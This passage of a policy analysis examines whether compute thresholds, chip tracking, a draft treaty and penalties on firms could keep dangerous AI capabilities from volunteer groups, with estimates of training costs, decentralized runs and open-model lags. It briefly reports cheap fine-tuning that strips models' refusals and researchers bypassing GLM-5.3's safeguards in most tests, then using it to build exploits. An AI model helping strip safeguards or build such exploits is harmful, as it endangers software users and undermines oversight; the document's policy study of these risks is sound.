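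The bill's wording leaves room for weak enforcement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets the department choose "periodic" site audits instead of timed signals. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating chips before an audit they expected. The bill's Senate sponsors conceded in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office that no tool is foolproof.

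Time-limited licences go further, because a chip would stop working properly unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. In one design, an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Foster originally wanted something similar, telling Reuters before the bill's introduction that chips without a proper export licence should be unable to start up. Ansari cites estimates that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

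Whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's data centres in a dispute. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Several governments could share the decision, but nobody has worked out the details.

### A treaty with much lower limits

None of these measures would do much to restrict a domestic volunteer group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The treaty is meant to stop everyone, including governments, from building AI far more capable than people, so its effect on grassroots releasers is incidental.

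Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Four set compute thresholds, and Scher and colleagues set the lowest ones. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Miotti and Wasil suggested an even lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP.

The treaty's main limits are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
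- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune a model that existed before the treaty.
- Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP need advance approval. Developers must hand over their code, give supervised access to their data and use only listed techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Each country has 120 days to register its clusters.

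Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore run small experiments but would be impractically slow for a forbidden training run. The times below for repeating the training of well-known open models use the same assumptions.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | A new run of this size |
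|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 days | Needs approval |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9 months | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | Banned |
| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 76 years | Banned |

The estimated training times are probably too short for the larger models, which would not fit in the memory of 16 chips during ordinary training. But a group that ignored the approval rule could reproduce GPT-J, a smaller model, in under two weeks on hardware it didn't have to register. Criminals reportedly used GPT-J to run WormGPT, so even this treaty would not keep every harmful model out of reach.

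The treaty would not recall models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those with published weights, but they hope to prevent large modifications.

The fine-tuning limit could stop a well-funded group from adding a great deal of new scientific knowledge to an old model, but it would hardly affect volunteers who make uncensored versions. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a person could train a 70-billion-weight model on about 24 billion fragments of text before reaching even the monitoring line of 10²² FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes far less training. A run of 10 million fragments would use about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and take less than five minutes on the 16 chips.

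The burden would fall on universities and companies with medium-sized clusters. They might have to move their chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this tolerable because cloud customers already work that way. But moving them would be a real loss to a hospital that bought its own machines to keep patients' records in the building.

The treaty would also give the American and Chinese governments enormous power, because a consortium anywhere that wanted to train another BLOOM would need the consent of both. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. They also suggest narrow legal powers and transparency rules to limit abuse. Their reply depends on the expectation that someone will otherwise build superintelligence, so a government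 that only wants to keep open models from helping terrorists would need a different justification for such a veto. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty currently has no political backing.

### Finding clusters that nobody declared

A limit of 16 H100s is useful only if inspectors can find larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by its cooling equipment. One image classifier detected every facility in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power a data centre of that size needs, and missed all four that drew less. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive appearance.

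Under the assumptions used for the treaty, 100 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. They would cost around $3 million at 2025 prices, which most volunteer groups could not afford but one with a rich backer could. Satellites would not help against such a project.

Paper trails would be more useful, because someone has to sell the chips, install them and supply the electricity, and national authorities can demand sales records or question technicians. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that tracking new chips from the factory remains workable at lower thresholds, because inspectors follow each chip and don't have to recognize a building. The weak point is older chips, of which they estimate about a million might remain unaccounted for, even after allowing for owners whom further research could probably identify. A state could hide a large cluster among these.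 A grassroots group has no government to hide it, but it also needs far fewer chips.

### What compute limits do to each activity

Even perfect detection would affect only activities that need a lot of hardware. The table uses the treaty's limits, which are far stricter than any current law.

| Activity | What it needs | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model like DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans it and makes it impractical on unregistered hardware |
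| Pretraining a model like GPT-J | About 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | Requires approval, but a small group could evade the rule |
| Fine-tuning | Usually far less than 10²² FLOP | Almost none |
| Quantizing | Modest hardware for a short time | Almost none |
| Copying | Storage and an internet connection | None |
| Running a small or compressed model | A laptop or gaming computer | None |
| Running the largest open models | Often more than a terabyte of fast memory | Allows it, but normally in a monitored facility |

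Compute limits therefore barely affect what most grassroots releasers do, except by keeping companies from training more capable models that releasers could modify. A government could prevent that training more directly by regulating the companies.

### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

The last row of the table matters because a published model is of little use to people who can't run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. Ferrari reports that the model then ranked fourth among all models on a widely used index, behind only closed American systems.

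K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to 4 bits each, they fill about 1,400 gigabytes, and the model needs more memory to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would occupy 18 of them, which would cost more than $560,000. Few individuals own that much hardware. A machine with this much accelerator memory would also exceed the treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes, so its owner would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

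Without a treaty, a person who doesn't own the hardware can rent enough chips for an afternoon or pay a company that already runs the model. An enthusiast can also load the weights into a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but makes the answers much slower. The hardware barrier therefore restricts private, continuous use more than occasional use.

A senior engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese company that publishes its models, told Cheung and Wang that releasing the weights of the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the compute to run them on a threatening scale and the United States already has better models. Zhipu benefits from that conclusion, but the point about scale is sound for some harms. Running thousands of automated hackers at once takes a great deal of hardware, but someone who wants help with one step in making a biological weapon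 may need only a few hours on a rented machine.

Smaller models remove most of the hardware barrier to running a model. Ferrari describes laptops, due in autumn 2026, that have up to 128 gigabytes of memory and can run models of roughly 120 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is about that size. Training it took five times as much compute as the treaty would allow, but one person could run it on such a laptop.

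Compression alone can't bring K3 down to that level, because fitting it into 128 gigabytes would leave less than 0.4 bits per weight, far too little to preserve a usable model. Someone would have to distil its abilities into a smaller model, which takes training. Large-scale distillation is therefore one of the few steps between an upstream release and a home computer where compute limits might make a difference. But a modest effort, such as fine-tuning an existing small model on K3's answers, could stay below every threshold in the treaty.

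### Whether controlling compute means controlling computing

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that AI is something ordinary networks of computers, software and data can do, rather than a separate technology that a government can isolate. In his view, a serious attempt to govern AI capabilities would therefore require control over all of distributed computing. He would rather regulate particular uses of AI.

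The objection overstates what current proposals demand. A threshold of 16 H100s would exempt nearly every home, school and small business, and specialized AI chips still differ enough from ordinary ones for a regulator to treat them separately. Mueller's alternative of regulating uses is also limited, because the authorities can't supervise what an anonymous person does with a downloaded model.

But a regulator would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to block the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They accept that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

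Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that reduces the computing power that training needs. Governments would ban work on more efficient general-purpose AI and check compliance through interviews, intelligence and protected whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The ban would keep inspectors out of people's homes, but it would extend control from hardware to what scientists may study, which is close to the expansion that Mueller fears. If a government will neither monitor home computers nor ban this research, its compute limits will gradually stop working.

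## Estimating how long compute limits hold as training gets cheaper

How long compute limits work depends on what a government wants from them. It may want to keep a particular capability, such as detailed help with making a pathogen, away from small groups. Or it may want to keep those groups far behind the leading companies, so that the most capable models always come from firms it can regulate. These aims need separate estimates because a group could fall further behind the leaders every year and still be able to train in 2031 the model that alarmed its government in 2026.

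### Why cheaper training helps small groups and leaders alike

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which benefits everyone, including the leaders.

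Both effects follow from one formula. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Together these give

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Either change lowers the i needed to reach a given performance p (the access effect) and raises the p that a given i yields (the performance effect).

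The access effect can be large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. In the typical sequence that Pilz and colleagues describe, a leading company is the first to train a model with a new capability, a mid-sized company can afford to do so later, and eventually an individual can too, by which time the leading company has more advanced models.

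Leaders also keep raising their spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the cost of training leading models has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Suppose a volunteer group's budget stays the same while a leader's follows that trend, and both have equally good chips and algorithms. Efficiency gains then help both equally, and the leader's advantage in computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 500-fold in five years. Leading companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap.

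A leader's advantage stops growing on tasks that have a performance ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which left leaders almost no room to improve and let later entrants catch up. Some dangerous tasks may have a ceiling too. If a model can already guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, a stronger model adds little to that danger, and the leaders' advantage on other tasks does not reduce it.

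Some specialized models never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor trained with only about 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the level at which the treaty described in the previous section would begin monitoring. Compute limits would offer little protection against a biological design tool trained with so little compute.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

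Let h be the factor by which computing power per dollar improves each year, and a the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The cost of that capability then falls by a factor of h × a each year. The time it takes to fall from an initial cost C₀ to an affordable cost C₁ is

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(h × a)

Suppose h is 1.37 and a is 3, so the cost falls by a factor of about 4.1 each year. A training run that costs $100 million today, roughly what OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4, would cost $100,000 after 4.9 years. An enthusiast with savings or a successful crowdfunding campaign could pay for that. These figures cover only compute, not data or skilled staff.

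Newer estimates change the answer, mainly through *a*. Epoch AI's dashboard now estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. That change alone shortens the wait only from 4.9 to 4.6 years.

Estimates of a are much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews them and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty.

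| Source of the estimate for a | h | a | Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with fixed data and model size | 1.49 | 1.6 | 2.4 times | 8.0 |
| Low end of Ho's range | 1.49 | 2 | 3.0 times | 6.3 |
| The example above, with newer hardware figures | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| Ho's best guess | 1.49 | 10 | 14.9 times | 2.6 |
| MIRI's highest estimate | 1.49 | 60 | 89 times | 1.5 |

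The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of the recent progress. MIRI identifies the model that reached each capability level with the least compute and measures how quickly that minimum fell. This method depends on a few models at each level, so a single unusual one can distort the trend. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, it would amount to a 244-million-fold improvement.

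Developers can also reduce a model's apparent training compute by distilling a stronger one, since researchers usually count only the compute that went into the new model. A grassroots group can do this only if it has access to a stronger model.

### What a restriction adds to the delay

In the original example, a small group would have to wait 4.9 years even if governments did nothing, because it couldn't yet afford the training, so the useful measure of a policy is how much time it adds to that wait.

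Suppose, for illustration, that restrictions slowed the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar from a factor of 1.37 to 1.1, and the yearly improvement in algorithms from a factor of 3 to 1.5. The cost would then fall by a factor of only 1.65 a year and take almost 14 years to drop from $100 million to $100,000, about nine years longer than without the restrictions.

Most of that gain comes from slower algorithmic progress. The wait would be 5.8 years if restrictions slowed only hardware progress, less than a year longer than with no policy, and 9.6 years if they slowed only algorithmic progress. Limits on chip sales act directly on hardware, so their lasting effect depends heavily on whether a chip shortage also slows algorithmic research.

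The same is true of legal limits expressed in FLOP, which chip prices don't affect. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after 4.2 years. If they become 1.5 times as efficient each year, that would take 11.4 years.

Restrictions can also keep chips from a group that can afford them. The delay then lasts until the group finds another supplier, which the drug-ingredient cases suggest can take as little as a few months.

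### Whether small builders get the same improvements

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

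Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Together they made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although their separate effects multiply to 21.7. Adding estimates from other research for better data and changes the team did not test brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

The team found a likely explanation by comparing two designs at different scales. Before 2017, many language models used the LSTM design, while nearly all current ones use the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. The team extended this trend, and a similar one for how developers divide compute between a model's size and its training data, to runs of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023 though far below the largest. This gave a total improvement of about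 3,360 times. The switch to the transformer and the change in how developers divide compute accounted for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, companies with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than small builders have. An improvement of less than 100 times over 11 years is at most about 1.5 times a year, roughly the rate at which hardware improves. At that rate, and with h at 1.49, the price of a capability that costs $100 million would take about eight and a half years to fall to $100,000.

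But the figure of about 76 applies to very small training runs, of around 10¹⁵ FLOP. The volunteers who trained GPT-J in 2021 used more than ten million times as much. At about 10²² FLOP, close to GPT-J's scale, the extrapolated improvement is 2.1 times a year, and the wait is about six years. The finding therefore suggests that the simple formula somewhat underestimates how long limits would last, but it doesn't show that amateurs get almost nothing from new algorithms.

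Even that extrapolation is uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data quality and left out the later stages of training that have driven much of the progress since 2023.

They also suggest that limits on compute might slow the discovery of new algorithms, because an innovation that pays off only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. This would support the 14-year scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their main finding but offers another possible reason for it. Let C be a model's capability, T the training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so that doubling A always doubles C. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case:

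C = min(A, T) × T

Here the smaller of A and T sets the limit. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until there is more compute. History may look like this only because researchers expected more compute every year and designed algorithms to use it. If governments stopped that growth, researchers might look for methods that work well with little compute. Compute limits would then redirect research instead of slowing it, and in the long run could help the groups they were meant to stop.

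### How training over the internet became possible

A group that can't afford a large cluster could instead combine many people's computers. The obstacle is the time those computers would spend communicating. In ordinary training, each chip or group of chips works on its own batch of data with its own copy of the model, and all of them exchange corrections after every batch to keep the copies identical. Inside a data centre, this exchange takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, over typical home connections, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run 5,000 years.

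A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. Each participant trains its copy alone for up to 500 batches and then shares only the overall change. The participants combine their changes, update their copies and repeat the process. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 500, with a small loss of quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

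Later methods also reduce the amount of data each participant sends, by rounding the numbers and transmitting only the most important changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the volume of each exchange more than 146-fold. Participants in that run computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run by the company Prime Intellect, chips were busy about 82% of the time for a model one-seventh the size.

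DiLoCo still requires each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers for large models. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into seven stages, so each participant needs to store only one. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes that each computer train its part of the model almost independently, but reports training only small prototypes.

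### The runs so far

The table lists the largest well-documented attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet. The compute figures use the same rule of thumb as the earlier estimates for GPT-J and BLOOM.

| Model | Year | Weights | Text fragments | Compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
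| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, though it did worse on some tests of common sense. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, about two years and eight months before the Covenant team matched it. Someone who wanted a capable model to pass on in March 2026 would have done much better to download one than to train one, since the best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

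The participants also differed from ordinary volunteers. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, whose combined memory exceeds the treaty's limit for unregistered clusters, so every participant would have had to register. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 at a time. They earned cryptocurrency for useful work, and people who join for the money should be easier to deter than people who join out of conviction.

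Pluralis-8B is smaller, but its training relied much more on ordinary people's equipment. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, which was 63% as efficient as a comparable data-centre system of H100 chips.

The Pluralis design could also allow decentralized training without open release. No participant ever holds all the weights, and Avraham and colleagues describe an extension meant to stop anyone from extracting them, so that the model's value stays with the people who trained it. If this worked, those people would have a commercial reason to keep the weights from redistributors.

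Covenant's later history shows how such a project might survive the loss of its leaders. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services, the team left its cryptocurrency network in April after a dispute over control of the network. Other participants restarted the team's projects from the published code and announced a trillion-weight model for May. The announcement is weak evidence that they could train such a model, because restarting the software is much easier than training a model 14 times the size of Covenant-72B.

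### Why small groups are unlikely to catch up this decade

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest company runs. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for company runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years (log(1,000) / log(4)), in late 2030. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or mid-2031, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times and probably reflects less rounding.

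Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs can keep growing so fast, because someone has to supply the computers. It considers two precedents:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to what companies used for the leading models of 2023 and 2024.
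- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been among the largest in the world in 2025.

Neither would be enough by the time the trends are supposed to meet. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grew 5 times a year, they would exceed 10³⁰ FLOP after five years, several hundred times more than a network as rich as Bitcoin's could manage. Companies may not sustain that growth either, but then the gap would close because they had slowed down.

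These precedents probably overstate what decentralized training can achieve. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, caution that Folding@home's operations don't translate directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Bitcoin miners bought their equipment to earn money, and a network that trains models and gives them away has no comparable income.

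Epoch AI suggests that these precedents leave room for runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, and that the current growth could therefore last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years, so growth would have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests.

Growth in the largest decentralized training runs may have slowed already. If the record had grown 20 times a year from Consilience 40B, it would have approached 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, which had appeared eight months earlier. One reason may be a change of priorities. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience, explained in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it had shown such training was possible and would now train several models in parallel to improve their quality.

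These forecasts cover only how far grassroots developers would trail the leading companies. A network the size of Folding@home could already train a model with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and with better algorithms than were available then. If a government considered that level of capability too dangerous to spread, the leading companies being far ahead of it would not reduce the danger.

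### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several data centres that it owns or rents, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community supplies the computers and no central body controls the run.

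The distinction helps explain why some experts are less worried. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, however many sites they spread it across. Their argument is reassuring about distributed training by large companies, though less relevant to a community that wants to train a weaker but still dangerous model.

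Kryś and colleagues have three main concerns about decentralized training. More groups could create advanced models, governments would find it harder to detect them, and it might be impossible to shut down a run or a finished model that operated across a network with no central controller. More generally, splitting hardware among many small sites weakens rules that apply only above a certain size.

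So far, training without central control is mostly an aspiration. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized. The two largest projects of 2026 still depended on identifiable organizations. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage from the American company Cloudflare, and in the Pluralis run a single service decided which machines could join. Start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, so they have investors and bank accounts that a regulator could reach. Threats of punishment could work against all of these organizations, at least until someone builds a training system that doesn't depend on them.

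Reinforcement learning, a newer kind of training, may suit volunteers better than pretraining does. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. Different computers can generate the attempts with little communication, even if their copies of the model are slightly out of date. Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2. But it started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had trained and published, so the project depended on another developer's release, as makers of uncensored models do.

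Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should suppress decentralized training, which could let people train models on private data without handing the data over and could reduce the power of a few large companies. They also stress that the new methods change where the compute can be but not how much a model needs, so chip export controls remain useful. They expect decentralized training to matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so.

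### How soon a home computer can run the same capability

An enthusiast can run a capable model long before they can train one. In its latest figures, based on data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. The following July, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%.

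The real lag is probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tailor them to particular tests. A small model that matches an older leading model on science questions may be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

Almost all the small models in the comparison came from companies such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The lag of 6 to 12 months therefore measures how quickly companies produce and publish compact models. It might lengthen if the companies' training were limited or if they kept those models private. Limits on what hobbyists can buy would not lengthen it, since hobbyists need only a gaming card.

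Renting is getting cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. These figures cover the cost of using models, not training them. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two to three years.

### What the delay is worth

The best argument for a temporary limit is that defences can improve while it lasts. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Before others can reproduce it, these companies can warn the government and use their stronger models to build defences. For instance, a model that finds security flaws can help software makers repair them before criminals find them with weaker models.

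Whether there is enough time depends on how long the defence takes to prepare and how fast training gets cheaper. Suppose governments needed four years to get DNA-synthesis companies worldwide to screen their orders. If a dangerous capability took 4.9 years to become affordable, the screening would be ready almost a year early. If it took 2.6 years, which is Ho's best guess, the screening would come more than a year too late. Governments would also lose some of that time if developers failed to notice the capability at first, which Pilz and colleagues consider likely without rigorous testing.

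Defence is harder in some fields than in others. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein-design model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For such capabilities, a delay of a few years may only postpone the harm, and they advise governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of the capabilities.

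Early evidence from computer security is mildly encouraging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and public services.

Kryś and colleagues argue that if decentralized training stays far behind the leaders and good defences are possible, governments may not need to intervene. The cost of training would then delay small groups without any new restriction. That argument holds only while the leading companies keep their weights private, because publishing them gives every small group the capability years before any could afford to train such a model.

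## Limiting what well-resourced firms release

Denying grassroots releasers a capability depends largely on rules and penalties for the firms whose models they would modify or pass on. Those firms are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so threats of punishment can deter them.

### Why nearly every firm has to comply

Suppose 12 firms could each train a model above some line of danger, and each has a 10% chance of publishing one in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one release is

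1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Each firm's yearly chance would have to fall to about 0.87%, less than a tenth of its starting value, to bring the combined yearly risk below 10%. Even then, the combined risk over three years would be about 27%.

If a government had authority over only six of the twelve firms and stopped all six from publishing, the yearly chance of a release would still be 47%, assuming the other six carried on as before.

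Real firms watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang quote one of its directors, who said the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from it. One release can therefore make others more likely. But several firms may answer to the same government, and a single decision in Beijing could change the plans of all the Chinese firms.

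The size of the penalty matters too. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. Three per cent of that revenue is about $3 million, so the €15 million cap would apply. Investors would barely notice a fine of that size. Losing access to the European market, or criminal charges against executives, would be a much stronger deterrent.

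### What the public inherits

The best published models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI ran its own tests on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published on 16 June 2026, and judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

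*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, looked only at hacking. On 70 separate tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company (about 20 hours' work for a human expert), GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind and its simulated networks have no active defenders. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

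Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's scoring method to hacking benchmarks and covers a newer model, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many abilities, combined into one score | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
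| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined into one score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

All five estimates fall between four and seven months, which is reassuring because their methods differ so much. But they compare release dates, and leading companies often use stronger models privately, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably longer.

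GLM-5.3 was the first open model to raise serious alarm about hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on software without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu.

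A test by Epoch AI offers similar evidence. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could compromise all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing per version. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. The $1,000 excludes the cost of developing the tests, which brought total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000.

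### Withholding weights and releasing in stages

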